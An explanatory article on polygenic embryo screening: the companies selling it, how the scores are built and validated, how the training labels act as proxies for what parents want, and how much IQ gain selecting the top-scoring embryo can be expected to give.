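# Choosing embryos by machine-learned polygenic scores: a case of optimizing an imperfect proxy

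## What is polygenic embryo screening, and who offers it?

Polygenic embryo screening ranks embryos from in vitro fertilization (IVF) by their polygenic scores. A polygenic score is a weighted sum of many DNA variants that predicts a trait, such as height, or the risk of a disease, such as type 2 diabetes. Parents who buy the service get a report on each embryo and then choose which one to have transferred to the womb. The screening does not alter the embryos' DNA. Fertility clinics often call it PGT-P, short for preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic conditions.

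The best-known sellers are the American startups Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight. Regulation helps explain why they are American. The United States does not regulate embryo testing, while Britain, Germany and France ban polygenic screening, though with loopholes, as Martschenko and Trejo (2026) note in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. The market is still small. About 100,000 American babies came from IVF in 2024, or 2.8% of all births, according to Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?*, and very few of their parents had seen a polygenic score.

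### From eggs to a choice

An IVF cycle begins with weeks of hormone treatment that makes a woman's ovaries ripen many eggs at once instead of the usual one. A doctor collects the eggs in a minor operation, and a laboratory fertilizes them and grows the embryos in a dish. Many embryos fail within days. Five to seven days after fertilization, the survivors have become blastocysts, balls of roughly a hundred cells, and an embryologist can biopsy them by taking a few cells from the outer layer, which would later form the placenta. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024), a review supported by the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology, describes how the laboratory reads the DNA in those cells, often reads the parents' DNA as well, and combines the two to reconstruct each embryo's whole sequence. The parents' samples help because a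 biopsy contains so little material. Orchid's biopsy takes five or six cells, according to its *Patient Information*.

The number of surviving embryos limits how much choice a couple has, and it varies widely. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post whose author declares a conflict of interest concerning Herasight, puts ten near the top of the usual range. *Utility and First Clinical Application of Screening Embryos for Polygenic Disease Risk* (Treff, Eccles and colleagues, 2019) reports that patients who use IVF to avoid a single-gene disease commonly get six or seven. But many of those patients are fertile, and people who use IVF because they cannot conceive, especially older women, often get fewer.

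Polygenic embryo screening is an awkward fit for the ordinary IVF patient. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, considers five or more embryos ideal and concludes that the technology suits couples able and willing to make ten better than it suits infertile couples. Some fertile couples go through IVF only to have embryos to rank. GeneSmith (2026), who has worked at two of the companies, wrote a buyers' guide, *The practical guide to superbabies*, which tells couples to expect two to four rounds to get enough embryos if the woman is between 25 and 35.

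### The older embryo tests

Clinics tested embryos for decades before anyone sold a polygenic score. PGT-A checks that an embryo has the right number of chromosomes; an extra copy of chromosome 21, for instance, causes Down syndrome. Doctors hope that PGT-A lowers the risk of miscarriage, though many experts doubt that it does. PGT-SR is for parents who carry a rearranged chromosome, and PGT-M is for those who might pass on a single-gene disease, such as cystic fibrosis or Huntington's disease.

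All of these tests check for something close to a yes-or-no fact. A PGT-M variant is usually rare, biologists partly or fully understand how it causes disease, and a child who inherits it has a moderate to very high chance of falling ill. Most common diseases, including heart disease, type 2 diabetes, schizophrenia and most cancers, are instead polygenic, meaning that hundreds or thousands of places in the genome each raise or lower the risk slightly. Upbringing, habits and chance also affect the risk.

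PGT-M and polygenic screening can both target breast cancer. A few people with the disease carry a damaging variant in the gene *BRCA1*, which raises the risk so much that clinics already use PGT-M to avoid passing it on. Most carry no such variant, and polygenic screening targets the remaining risk, which is spread across many variants.

A polygenic test therefore gives a probability, and often a modest one. In an example from Capalbo and colleagues, a disease affects 10% of people, and one person's polygenic score puts their risk at three times the average. That person still has a 70% chance of never getting the disease. Most of the people who do get it will have had scores below the tester's cutoff for "high risk."

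### Variants, association studies and scores

A variant is a place in the genome where people differ, usually by one DNA letter. People inherit two copies of nearly every such place, one from each parent, so a person can carry zero, one or two copies of the version associated with, for example, greater height or a higher risk of diabetes.

Researchers identify which versions of a variant are associated with a trait by running a genome-wide association study, or GWAS. They test each of millions of variants in a large group of people, now often hundreds of thousands of adults whose DNA and health records are in a research database. For height, they check whether people with two copies of a particular version are a little taller, on average, than people with none. The study yields an estimated effect for every variant. These effects are tiny. Porneso gives a range of 0.1 to 1 millimeter per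 copy for a height-raising variant.

To calculate a polygenic score, the analyst multiplies the number of copies of each variant by its estimated effect per copy, called its weight, and adds up the results. If an embryo has two copies of a variant with an estimated effect of 0.5 millimeters and one copy of another with an estimated effect of 0.2 millimeters, those two variants add 1.2 millimeters to its score. Real scores include thousands of variants or far more. Nucleus's latest intelligence model uses about seven million, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. Companies set the weights using statistics and machine learning.

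The weights in a polygenic score come from adults who have already lived much of their lives, but companies apply them to embryos that will live later and in other places. The weights also reflect associations, which aren't necessarily causal. Most variants in a score have no known function. Typically, each is near an unidentified variant that does affect the body, and the two tend to be inherited together.

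Embryos from the same two parents have different scores because each egg and each sperm carries a random half of the parent's DNA. If the mother has one copy of a genetic variant that raises height, each embryo has an even chance of inheriting it from her. If she has two, every embryo inherits one, so her contribution there doesn't help tell the embryos apart. Full siblings inherit the same parental copies for about half of their DNA. Screening uses the differences in the other half to choose among embryos, but it cannot supply a variant that neither parent carries.

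Sometimes a single genetic variant affects an embryo's risk more than all the others. GeneSmith describes a couple, Victoria and Marshall Fritz, who wanted to avoid passing on her type 1 diabetes. Marshall carried a variant that cuts the risk of the disease by about 97%, and four of their embryos were almost certain not to develop it. Type 1 diabetes is unusual among polygenic diseases in having variants this strong. For most conditions companies screen for, the differences between siblings come from many small effects, so the gap between the best embryo and the average one is smaller.

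### The companies and what they sell

Treff and colleagues, all employees or founders of Genomic Prediction, described the first clinical case in December 2019. Two men with family histories of heart disease, stroke, breast cancer and type 2 diabetes made embryos with a donor's eggs. The company tested six embryos for chromosome errors and for twelve polygenic conditions. One sample failed. The other five had normal chromosomes, but two scored in about the top 1% for breast cancer risk, at more than twice the average. The couple decided to go through another cycle before transferring an embryo.

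At that stage, the company labeled an embryo "high risk" for a disease if its score fell in the top 2% of the population, and "normal risk" otherwise. It later added an "embryo health score" that combines the separate disease risks into one number. In 2021 Genomic Prediction announced the birth of the first baby born after its polygenic screening, a girl. Her father, a neurologist, appears in WHYY's *Startup offers genetic testing that promises to predict healthiest embryo*.

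Orchid followed in 2023. It sequences nearly the whole genome, whereas Genomic Prediction read a selection of variants, so Orchid can also find new mutations that neither parent carries. Both firms screened only for disease and declined to score height or intelligence, although Astral Codex Ten points out that scoring those traits would have been a trivial extension of their existing work.

That restraint lasted until the summer of 2025. In June, Nucleus Genomics, which had been selling genetic tests to adults, launched Nucleus Embryo. Customers could have Genomic Prediction test their embryos, forward the raw data to Nucleus, and receive predictions of IQ, height and eye color. A month later, Herasight launched publicly with scores for 17 diseases and its own IQ predictor. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* describes the disease scores. The company also publicly attacked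 its competitors' methods, especially Nucleus's.

By 2026 the four companies had settled into two pairs. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, from May 2026, lists what Orchid, Nucleus and Herasight score. Prices are harder to find, and the available figures date from different years. Orchid's page mentions "premium pricing" and a financing partner but no sum, so the figure below is from the Genetic Literacy Project in 2024. The Nucleus price, from CBS News' *Nucleus Genomics CEO explains how "genetic optimization" tools help parents select traits*, is for IVF+, a package covering both parents and up to 20 embryos.

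| Company | What it scores | Reported price | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | Disease only | $3,250 for five embryos (2025) | Astral Codex Ten |
| Orchid | Disease only | $2,500 per embryo (2024) | Genetic Literacy Project |
| Nucleus Genomics | Disease, IQ, height, BMI, eye and hair color, baldness, acne, left-handedness | $30,000 for IVF+ | CBS News |
| Herasight | Disease, IQ, height, BMI, longevity | Up to $50,000 (2026) | Al Majalla |

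Herasight has since added a cheaper product that covers health but not IQ; a commenter on GeneSmith's guide says it costs $20,000. Nucleus advertises screening for more than 2,000 traits and conditions, but presumably the great majority are rare single-gene disorders, which don't require a polygenic score. For most buyers, IVF is a large part of the bill. A cycle costs $15,000 to $20,000 in America, according to Al Majalla, and GeneSmith estimates that a couple starting from nothing will spend $55,000 to $150,000 in all.

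In early 2024, Capalbo and colleagues put the number of couples who had paid Genomic Prediction in the low hundreds. Two years later, the companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens of babies, possibly hundreds, had been born as a result. Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, told CBS News that his company alone had helped thousands of families, though that total may include buyers of its tests for adults. The sales network is growing faster than the number of children, and Nucleus Genomics' *Southern California Reproductive Center Joins Nucleus IVF+ Network as Patient Demand Accelerates* (2026) reports more than 160 clinics. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine advises against clinical use because it considers the evidence too weak. The companies answer that they have validated their scores carefully.

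### What parents want, and what they can rank

Customers who have spoken to reporters mostly want ordinary things for their children. Christian Ward, a Las Vegas accountant with type 1 diabetes, told NPR that he did not want a child of his to always be thinking about blood sugar. Max Reilly, a Herasight customer in British Columbia, has seen what Alzheimer's does to people and hopes to spare his children that. He would also like them to be as smart as possible. Arthur Zey and Chase Popp, who picked their son's embryo from six, hoped above all that he would have a long life. Zey described the moment of choice to Al Majalla as "Okay, it kind of seems like this one is better."

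These parents ranked embryos by numbers on a report because they could not know how long or how well each child would live. The target is the outcome a chooser cares about, such as a child's lifelong health. A proxy is a measurable quantity that the chooser optimizes in its place. Polygenic scores are proxies, and a parent who transfers the top-scoring embryo is optimizing one directly.

The proxy often has several layers, because parents with a dozen or more scores per embryo need some way to trade them off. Most parents GeneSmith has spoken to first rule out any embryo with an exceptionally high risk of a serious disease, then choose the one that does best on the one or two scores they care about most. A few build spreadsheets with a weight for every condition. Others rely on the company's composite score, which also depends on someone's choice of weights. Metacelsus (2026), a prospective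 father with five scored embryos, explains in the post *Embryo selection and economic discounting* that such scores typically weight each disease by the years of life lost to it and the years lived in poor health. Heart disease gets a large weight because it has been the leading cause of death in the United States since at least 1950. But a boy born in 2027 with a high genetic risk of heart disease probably wouldn't develop it until middle age, around 2072, and Metacelsus expects treatments to be very different by then. A composite could therefore predict every disease correctly and still rank the embryos wrongly, because its weights reflect how much harm each disease does now.

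## How is a score built, and what is it trained to predict?

The early steps in estimating a polygenic score's weights, one for each variant, are standard in genetics and fairly uncontroversial. Choosing what the score should be trained to predict is harder, because no database directly records "lifelong health" or "intelligence."

### One regression per variant

In a typical GWAS, a laboratory reads each participant's DNA at 500,000 to a million places, and analysts infer millions of others by computer, as Capalbo and colleagues describe. They can do this because of linkage disequilibrium, the tendency of nearby variants to pass from parent to child together. If almost everyone with a G at one place in a fully sequenced reference group also has a T a little further along, a participant with the G probably has the T too.

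The analysts then fit a regression for each variant in turn:

$$y_i = a + b_j x_{ij} + \text{adjustments} + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the trait of person $i$, such as height, and $x_{ij}$ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) that the person has of one version of variant $j$. The constant $a$ is a baseline, and $e_i$ covers everything the equation leaves out. The analysts want to estimate $b_j$, the average change in the trait per copy. The adjustments usually include age, sex and about ten numbers that summarize the person's ancestry. Without the ancestry numbers, any variant more common in Scotland than in Sicily would seem to increase height, because Scots are taller on average. For a disease, the analysts use the same setup but estimate the change in the odds of being ill.

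Even a huge study measures these effects imprecisely. Height has a standard deviation of about 7 centimeters among adults of one sex. In a study of half a million people, the standard error of $b_j$ is about 0.15 millimeters for a variant whose rarer version makes up 30% of all copies. The smallest true effects are around 0.1 millimeters, too small for the study to detect reliably. A recent GWAS of more than 430,000 people found statistically significant links between cognitive ability and 608 common variants. Nearly all of the seven million variants in Nucleus's intelligence score therefore have no individually established link to intelligence.

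In symbols, the score for a person or an embryo is

$$S = \sum_j w_j x_j$$

The obvious choice is to set each weight $w_j$ equal to the estimated effect $b_j$. That gives a poor score.

### Turning raw effects into weights

Linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between nearby variants, is the main reason a score can't simply add up the raw GWAS estimates. Suppose one variant adds 0.5 millimeters per copy, and an equally common neighbor has no effect of its own but a correlation of 0.8 with the first. Because the GWAS tests the neighbor alone, the neighbor appears to add 0.4 millimeters. A score that includes both counts 0.9 millimeters for a real effect of 0.5, and a causal variant can have dozens of such neighbors.

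With all variants on a common scale, the raw effects are on average $b = R\beta$, where $\beta$ holds the true effects and $R$ the correlations between variants. Multiplying $b$ by the inverse of $R$ would in principle recover $\beta$, but many neighboring variants are so strongly correlated that the inversion greatly magnifies the noise in $b$.

The noise is a problem even for a variant with no neighbors, because the largest estimates are large partly by chance. Shrinking all the estimates toward zero corrects for this. If true effects scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 millimeters and the standard error is 0.15, the best guess for any effect is about 31% of its estimate, so an estimate of 0.3 millimeters becomes 0.09.

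In the simplest method, the analyst drops variants with weak evidence of association and those linked to a stronger neighbor, choosing the cutoffs that work best in a separate dataset. Newer methods are designed to keep more of the information.

The lasso fits all the variants together. It looks for the weights that minimize

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty on the total size of the weights. A variant gets a nonzero weight only if that weight reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. The lasso therefore tends to keep one or two variants from a linked cluster and set the weights of the rest to exactly zero. The analyst chooses the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, by testing several values on people outside the training data.

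LDpred2 is a Bayesian method, which means that it starts with an assumption and updates it with data. Here the assumption is about the trait's genetic architecture, meaning what share of variants have any effect and how large those effects usually are. The program combines this assumption with the raw GWAS effects and a table of correlations between variants in people of similar ancestry. It then averages over the many sets of true effects that could have produced the data, so linked variants share the weight for one real effect. In a typical application, *Using parent-offspring pairs and trios to estimate indirect genetic effects in education* ran LDpred2 on GWAS results on schooling from 765,283 people, estimated the architecture from the same data, and obtained weights for 809,503 variants.

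SBayesRC, which Herasight used for its intelligence score, adds biological information to the starting assumption. Variants are more likely to have an effect if they lie in stretches of DNA that have barely changed over millions of years or that are active in developing brain tissue. If ten linked variants have identical statistics, SBayesRC gives more of the weight to the one in an active stretch, while LDpred2 does not favor it.

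### How much of this is machine learning?

Sellers and critics describe how scores are built in different terms. Nucleus Genomics' press release *Genomics Goes Public* (2025) advertises disease scores as open-weight AI models. In *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk* (2021), Tellier, Eccles and colleagues, several of them from Genomic Prediction, credit machine learning on large genomic datasets. The Infinitesimal's critical blog post *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* says there is "very little AI involved," only a great many ordinary regressions, some penalized ones, and a weighted sum.

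The two sides are describing the same thing. The lasso and its Bayesian relatives are supervised machine learning in the textbook sense, because they fit parameters to labeled examples and analysts check the result on people whose data were not used in the fitting. But an embryo's score is a weighted sum calculated directly from its DNA, without anything like a deep neural network. Anyone with the weights could compute it in a large enough spreadsheet.

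Scores have stayed linear partly because of how geneticists share data. Most groups publish an effect and a p-value for each variant and keep the individual records private. Those summaries don't show how variants act in combination. Even with individual records, this would be hard to learn, since seven million variants form nearly 25 trillion pairs and the largest biobanks have hundreds of thousands of people, or at most a few million. There may also be few interactions to find, since Capalbo and colleagues report that the effects of variants in polygenic scores mostly add up, with few signs that one variant changes the effect of another.

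Researchers have improved prediction by fitting more variants at once. Depope, Bajzik and colleagues (2026) analyzed 17 million variants jointly, using half a million whole-genome sequences, and achieved the highest accuracy yet reported for predicting height.

### Reading an embryo from a few cells

To apply the weights, a company needs to know which variants the embryo carries. A biopsy yields so few cells that the laboratory has to copy their DNA many times before reading it. Sometimes only one parent's version at a given place gets copied. This error, called allele dropout, makes an embryo with two different versions look as if it had two of the same.

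Laboratories can solve most of this problem with the parents' DNA. Each chromosome that a parent passes on combines long stretches from the parent's own two copies, usually with no more than a few switches between them. Once a laboratory has sequenced both parents, it mainly needs to work out which of the mother's two copies and which of the father's two the embryo inherited at each place, so there are only four possibilities.

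*Whole-genome risk prediction of common diseases in human preimplantation embryos* tested the approach on 110 embryos from ten couples. The researchers compared their genome reconstructions with tissue from the children later born. At the genome sites used in polygenic scores, 99.0% to 99.4% of the results were correct for five-day-old embryos, and 97.2% to 99.1% for three-day-old ones. According to Treff and colleagues, Genomic Prediction had already reported more than 99% agreement between small and large DNA samples in 2019. They told patients to expect fewer than 5% of biopsies to yield no detectable DNA.

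Herasight's *ImputePGTA* describes an algorithm that reconstructs an embryo's whole genome from much less data. It uses the parents' genomes and data from PGT-A, the chromosome count included in more than half of American IVF cycles. For PGT-A, a laboratory typically reads only two to six of every thousand DNA letters. The algorithm is a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for inferring a sequence of unseen states from incomplete evidence. Here, the unseen state is which pair of parental copies the embryo has inherited at each point along the chromosome.

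A rough calculation shows why so little data can be enough. In a stretch of ten million letters, the laboratory might read 40,000. A person's two copies differ at about one letter in a thousand, so about 40 of those readings fall where the mother's copies differ. Each is a weak clue, because the reading could have come from the father's side. But the inherited DNA rarely switches from one of her copies to the other, so most of the 40 are clues to the same copy, and together they usually show which one the embryo inherited. The algorithm also gives a confidence level for its results. Its main weakness is that it depends on correct information about which of a parent's variants sit together on the same copy, and errors there carry over to the embryo's inferred genome. According to Herasight's *ImputePGTA*, couples can now get the company's scores through their local clinic.

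The remaining errors should have little effect on an embryo's score. If 1% of its variants, chosen at random, are misread by one copy, and the variants are of typical frequency, the errors add about 5% to the variation in scores among siblings. The measured score still has a correlation of about 0.98 with the true one. Capalbo and colleagues also list biopsy error among the factors with at most a minor effect. New mutations and large rearrangements are harder to detect, but polygenic scores usually leave them out. An embryo's score is therefore nearly as good as the same score in an adult, and how good that is depends on what the score was trained to predict.

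### What an intelligence score learns from

In machine learning, the outcome that a model learns to predict is its label. The label for an intelligence score must be something researchers measured in a very large number of people who also gave DNA. It is often the result of a 13-question test of verbal and numerical reasoning that takes a few minutes. UK Biobank, a British research database of about half a million volunteers, gave this test to many of its participants and calls it "fluid intelligence." PGS Catalog's *Polygenic Score (PGS) ID* (2023), an entry in a public repository of polygenic scores, lists a score for the same test with the trait name "Intelligence quotient."

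Herasight also chose this test as its main label. In April 2026 the company published how it built its intelligence score, but it withheld the exact method and the weights, which it treats as trade secrets. After setting siblings aside for later checks, it had test results from 182,276 people.

The test is noisy. When volunteers take it twice, the two results have a correlation of about 0.61, so its reliability, the share of variation in results that reflects the trait rather than measurement error, is about 61%. Measurement error from something like a bad night's sleep is unrelated to a person's DNA, so it makes the weights less precise without biasing them, and more data makes up for it. For estimating weights, 182,276 of these results are about as useful as 110,000 results without error.

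A label can also be systematically wrong. If test scores depend partly on something parents don't much care about, such as speed at mental arithmetic, a larger sample will only make the estimate of that more precise. So it is worth asking whether each of Herasight's choices brought the label closer to the target or only made the label easier to predict.

When people had taken the test several times, the company averaged their results, which reduces noise and has no obvious downside.

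The next choice is less clear. For each of UK Biobank's 11 core cognitive tasks, Herasight created many versions of the result by rescaling the scores, weighting the questions differently, using data about how the person took the test where it could, and adjusting for different sets of background factors. It ran a quick GWAS on every version to estimate how much of the variation common variants could explain, then kept the version with the strongest genetic signal.

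Whether that helped depends on why the chosen version had the strongest genetic signal. Giving less weight to a badly worded question reduces noise, which strengthens the signal and brings the label closer to the target. But the signal also gets stronger if the label shifts toward another trait that DNA predicts better. Common variants predict height much better than they predict any reasoning test, so an unlimited search for the most predictable measurement would end up measuring height. A version could even be chosen because it reflects family background, since associations among unrelated people include some of that. Herasight compared only different scorings of the same task, which leaves little room for the label to shift, but its selection rule favors a stronger signal equally whether it comes from less noise or from such a shift.

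Many volunteers had skipped some of the tasks. Herasight estimated their missing cognitive scores with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. The network used non-genetic information, including people's demographic details, socioeconomic position and occupation. It is the only part of the pipeline that resembles modern AI, and it was used to fill in missing training labels rather than to analyze DNA.

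This choice mostly makes the label easier to predict. A reasoning score guessed from someone's job partly measures the job. A GWAS on such guesses will pick up variants associated with social position for any reason, including having had well-off parents. Herasight limited this problem by using the filled-in scores only to help choose among versions and as extra inputs to the model. The main label and the outcomes in its key checks came from real test results. But the extra inputs still influence the final weights, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

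Herasight made the opposite choice with educational attainment, giving up data to get a label nearer to the target. Years of schooling are a convenient label because nearly every large study asks about them. The schooling data from 765,283 people would have been more than four times the size of Herasight's test sample, and education shares about half of its genetic influences with intelligence. Herasight left it out because scores for education lose much of their predictive power when researchers compare siblings, and parents choosing embryos are choosing among siblings. Some information about schooling still entered the score, because Herasight combined its own results with public GWAS of related traits, including academic ones, to gain statistical power. The autoencoder also used clues about occupation, which is related to education.

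The finished score explained 16.4% of the variation in the reasoning test among unrelated people, where earlier scores had not passed 10%. That result alone doesn't show whether the score predicts more than answers to the test's 13 questions, but a check in the United States suggests it does. American children aged nine and ten had taken ten quite different tests, covering vocabulary, memory, attention and processing speed, and Herasight combined the results into one measure of general ability. Children with a polygenic score one standard deviation higher scored, on average, 0.38 standard deviations higher on that measure, close to the 0.41 for the test used in training. Herasight's own employees did the analysis. If the result holds up, the score is not specific to one short British test, and the label it was trained on does reflect something broader.

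### Nucleus's two families of models

Nucleus has been more open about its disease scores than about its intelligence score. Most of its early disease scores were developed by others, if its rival Herasight is right. Herasight examined five reports that Nucleus produced up to June 2025 and concluded that nine of the disease scores were apparently free public models, nearly all from studies at least five years old. The score for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder reportedly used 12 variants, and the one for Parkinson's disease reportedly used 50.

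In October 2025 Nucleus released Origin, a family of nine disease models, and made the weights public. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025), which Nucleus's founder co-authored, describes nine scores that match the release. Cordogan and colleagues pooled GWAS results from about 1.5 million people for Alzheimer's disease, breast and prostate cancer, coronary artery disease, hypertension, endometriosis, rheumatoid arthritis, and type 1 and type 2 diabetes.

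Geneticists grade such scores by how much of the variation in liability they explain. Liability is an assumed continuous disease risk, and a person falls ill when it passes a threshold. Origin's best score, for type 2 diabetes, explains 22.9%. *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* reports 21% for Herasight's score for the same disease. For Alzheimer's, prostate cancer and type 2 diabetes, Origin's scores capture more than three quarters of what common variants are thought to contribute, so larger studies of common variants can't improve those three much.

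Vitruvian, which followed in September 2026, covers intelligence and physical traits such as height. According to InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026), the company trained it on data from more than a million people and validated it on more than 40,000 siblings. Radar Digital reports that the intelligence model explained about 19% of the cognitive variation in the company's evaluation. That is close to Herasight's 16.4%, although the two companies may not have measured the same thing.

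Neither outlet names the label used to train the intelligence model, and a parent would need to know it to compare the two products. GWAS based on cognitive tests have reached a little over 430,000 people, while those with more than a million used years of schooling. So either the figure of a million participants covers everyone whose data went into any of the Vitruvian models, including the one for height, or the intelligence model probably learned partly from education, the label that Herasight rejected.

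### Labels from hospital records

For diseases, the label is usually a recorded diagnosis, which researchers assemble from hospital codes, operations, prescriptions and volunteers' own reports. Herasight's 17 disease scores combine results from UK Biobank, Finland's FinnGen project, the US Million Veteran Program and other sources. Each score has weights for about 7.3 million variants. The type 2 diabetes score draws on data from roughly 250,000 people with the disease and 1.5 million without it.

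A diagnosis is a much better proxy for what parents care about than a reasoning test, since a child is clearly better off without diabetes. But medical records have errors too. Capalbo and colleagues point out that many diseases are hard to diagnose and that one name can cover several different conditions, in which case the score reflects an average of their causes. People who haven't seen a doctor count as healthy, and so do people who will fall ill later. The latter error matters most for Alzheimer's, because most UK Biobank volunteers are still younger than the age at which dementia usually starts. A yes-or-no label also ignores severity, so someone who controls mild diabetes with diet counts the same as someone who has lost a foot to it.

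Some of these errors are random, and the enormous samples reduce their effect. Others are systematic, because volunteers had to survive long enough to join a study and be willing to take part, and both depend on health. If people with severe schizophrenia rarely volunteer, a score built from volunteers will be based mostly on milder cases. Pooling data from several countries reduces the effect of any one health system's quirks, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the countries share.

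### From DNA letters to a good life

A parent who picks the top-scoring embryo is thus relying on a chain of proxies. The variants that the laboratory reads are proxies for unknown causal variants nearby. Their weights are fitted to a recorded label, such as a test result or a hospital code, which is a proxy for the trait. The trait is in turn a proxy for what the parent wants, which is the child's wellbeing.

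If the errors at each link in such a chain are unrelated, the correlations multiply, so three links with correlations of 0.7 leave an overall correlation of 0.34. Better data can strengthen some links more than others. Larger GWAS and biological annotations help to locate the causal variants, and longer tests or more careful diagnoses would bring the label closer to the trait. Neither improves the last link, because companies don't train their scores on wellbeing.

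Herasight did look at that link for its intelligence score, using pairs of adult siblings in UK Biobank. A sibling whose score was one standard deviation higher had, on average, 0.15 standard deviations more education and 0.10 standard deviations more family income. Higher-scoring siblings also rated their health slightly better and were more satisfied with their friendships. They were not detectably happier or more satisfied with their work, though the sample may have been too small to reveal a modest difference.

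## How much does choosing the highest-scoring embryo change a trait?

Studies of adult siblings, like Herasight's, estimate how much a trait differs between siblings for a given difference in score. A couple choosing among embryos also needs to know how far the best score in the batch is likely to be above the average. A short formula combines the two. The sellers' and skeptics' figures both fit this formula, so the two sides disagree mostly about which numbers to put in it.

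The formula gives the gain, which is the expected difference in a trait between a child from the top-scoring embryo and one from an embryo picked at random from the same batch. A random pick is a fair comparison because a clinic without polygenic scores chooses embryos for reasons that have little to do with the trait, such as appearance under a microscope.

### The formula

$$G_n = \sigma \times \beta_w \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}} \times E_n$$

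Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the trait, which for IQ is 15 points by definition.

The within-family effect, $\beta_w$, measures how strongly score differences between siblings predict trait differences between them. If it is 0.4, a sibling whose score is one standard deviation higher averages 0.4 standard deviations higher in the trait. When a score works as well between siblings as between strangers, $\beta_w$ is the square root of the share of trait variation the score explains. Doubling that share therefore raises the gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo by only 41%.

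The factor $\sqrt{1/2}$, about 0.71, is there because siblings' scores vary less than strangers' scores do.

$E_n$ accounts for the number of embryos, $n$. It is the highest of $n$ random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, averaged over many repetitions. It is 1.163 for five draws and 1.539 for ten. It rises slowly because values far above the mean are rare, so each extra draw is less likely to beat the best so far.

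The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that the parents look at only one score, and that the chosen embryo becomes a child.

### Why siblings have half the variance

The variance of a polygenic score among one couple's embryos is, on average, half its variance among unrelated people. For example, if a variant's two versions are equally common, the number of copies of one version (0, 1 or 2) has a variance of ½ among unrelated people. A parent with one copy of each version adds a variance of ¼ among the embryos, and a parent with two identical copies adds none. Half of all parents are of each kind, so the average parent adds ⅛ and the average couple adds ¼, which is half of ½. The same ratio holds for rarer variants and for a score that adds up thousands of variants. The rest of the variance among unrelated people is between families, so a couple can't select on it.

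Couples differ somewhat in how much their embryos vary, depending on how many variants they carry in two different versions. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) showed mathematically that parents with high scores can expect the same gain as parents with low ones.

The one-half also assumes that people choose partners without regard to anything related to the score, but people tend to choose partners like themselves, which geneticists call assortative mating. The Infinitesimal cites correlations between partners of 0.23 for IQ and 0.48 for education. Over generations, this makes scores differ more between families, while the embryos of any one couple vary about as much as before. The share of the variance found among siblings therefore falls from ½ to roughly ½(1 − m), where m is the correlation between partners' scores. If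 m is 0.05, the gain is 2.5% smaller than the formula predicts. If m were 0.23, the same as the correlation for IQ, the gain would be 12% smaller.

The true loss is probably between those two, since a score captures only part of what people notice in each other. Karavani and colleagues found no detectable loss for height when they compared 102 real couples with randomly matched pairs, though the real couples were from an older generation. The loss also depends on why partners resemble each other. If people pair up by social class, and class isn't heritable, their embryos vary as much as other couples' embryos, according to The Infinitesimal's follow-up post, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*.

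### Nucleus's 14.3 points

For Nucleus's intelligence model, which explains about 19% of the variation, the square root is 0.436. Treating that as the within-family effect, the expected gain from ten embryos is

$$15 \times 0.436 \times 0.707 \times 1.539 \approx 7.1 \text{ IQ points}$$

With five embryos, the average gain over many couples is 5.4 points. A gain of 7.1 points would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 68th.

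The company advertised a figure of 14.3 points. Radar Digital explains that this is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, and that by Nucleus's own method, the gain over an average embryo is about 7.2 points. The gap is twice the gain because the bell curve is symmetric, so the lowest-scoring embryo is expected to be as far below the average as the highest-scoring one is above it. For five embryos the gap is 10.8 points. A couple would benefit by the full gap only if they would otherwise have transferred their lowest-scoring embryo.

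The two numbers are easy to confuse. Startup Fortune's headline, which appears on Simplify's *Nucleus Genomics* page, said the model "can add 14 IQ points," although the text below it noted that the company's white paper showed a smaller gain. *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) made the distinction correctly and cited an outside analysis that put the advantage over an average embryo closer to 5 points. The formula gives about the same advantage for five embryos.

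A real gain of 14.3 points from choosing among ten embryos would require a far better score, with a within-family effect of 0.88. Such a score would explain about 77% of the variation in IQ. Karavani and colleagues assume that all genetic differences together explain 60% to 80%, so even a perfect genetic predictor might not be enough.

### Weaker scores and failed transfers

The gain is proportional to the within-family effect. If the true effect is half of 0.436, perhaps because the score predicts differences between siblings much less accurately than differences between unrelated people, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gains 3.6 points.

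An extra embryo adds most when there are few to choose from. With Nucleus's score, going from one embryo to two adds 2.6 points, while going from nine to ten adds a quarter of a point. Karavani and colleagues put the typical IVF cycle at five viable embryos, a number at which the gain still rises steeply with each extra embryo.

Some of those embryos would not lead to a birth if transferred. Suppose each transfer has a 50% chance of success, regardless of the embryo's score, and the couple works down the ranking until one succeeds. The child then comes from the highest-scoring of the embryos that could have succeeded, which would be only about five out of ten. The average gain falls from 7.1 points to 5.2. The 50% figure is illustrative, but some loss of this kind is unavoidable.

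| Embryos | $E_n$ | Gain in IQ points, effect 0.436 | Gain if the effect is half as large | Gain if half of transfers fail (effect 0.436) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.846 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 1.867 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 7.0 |

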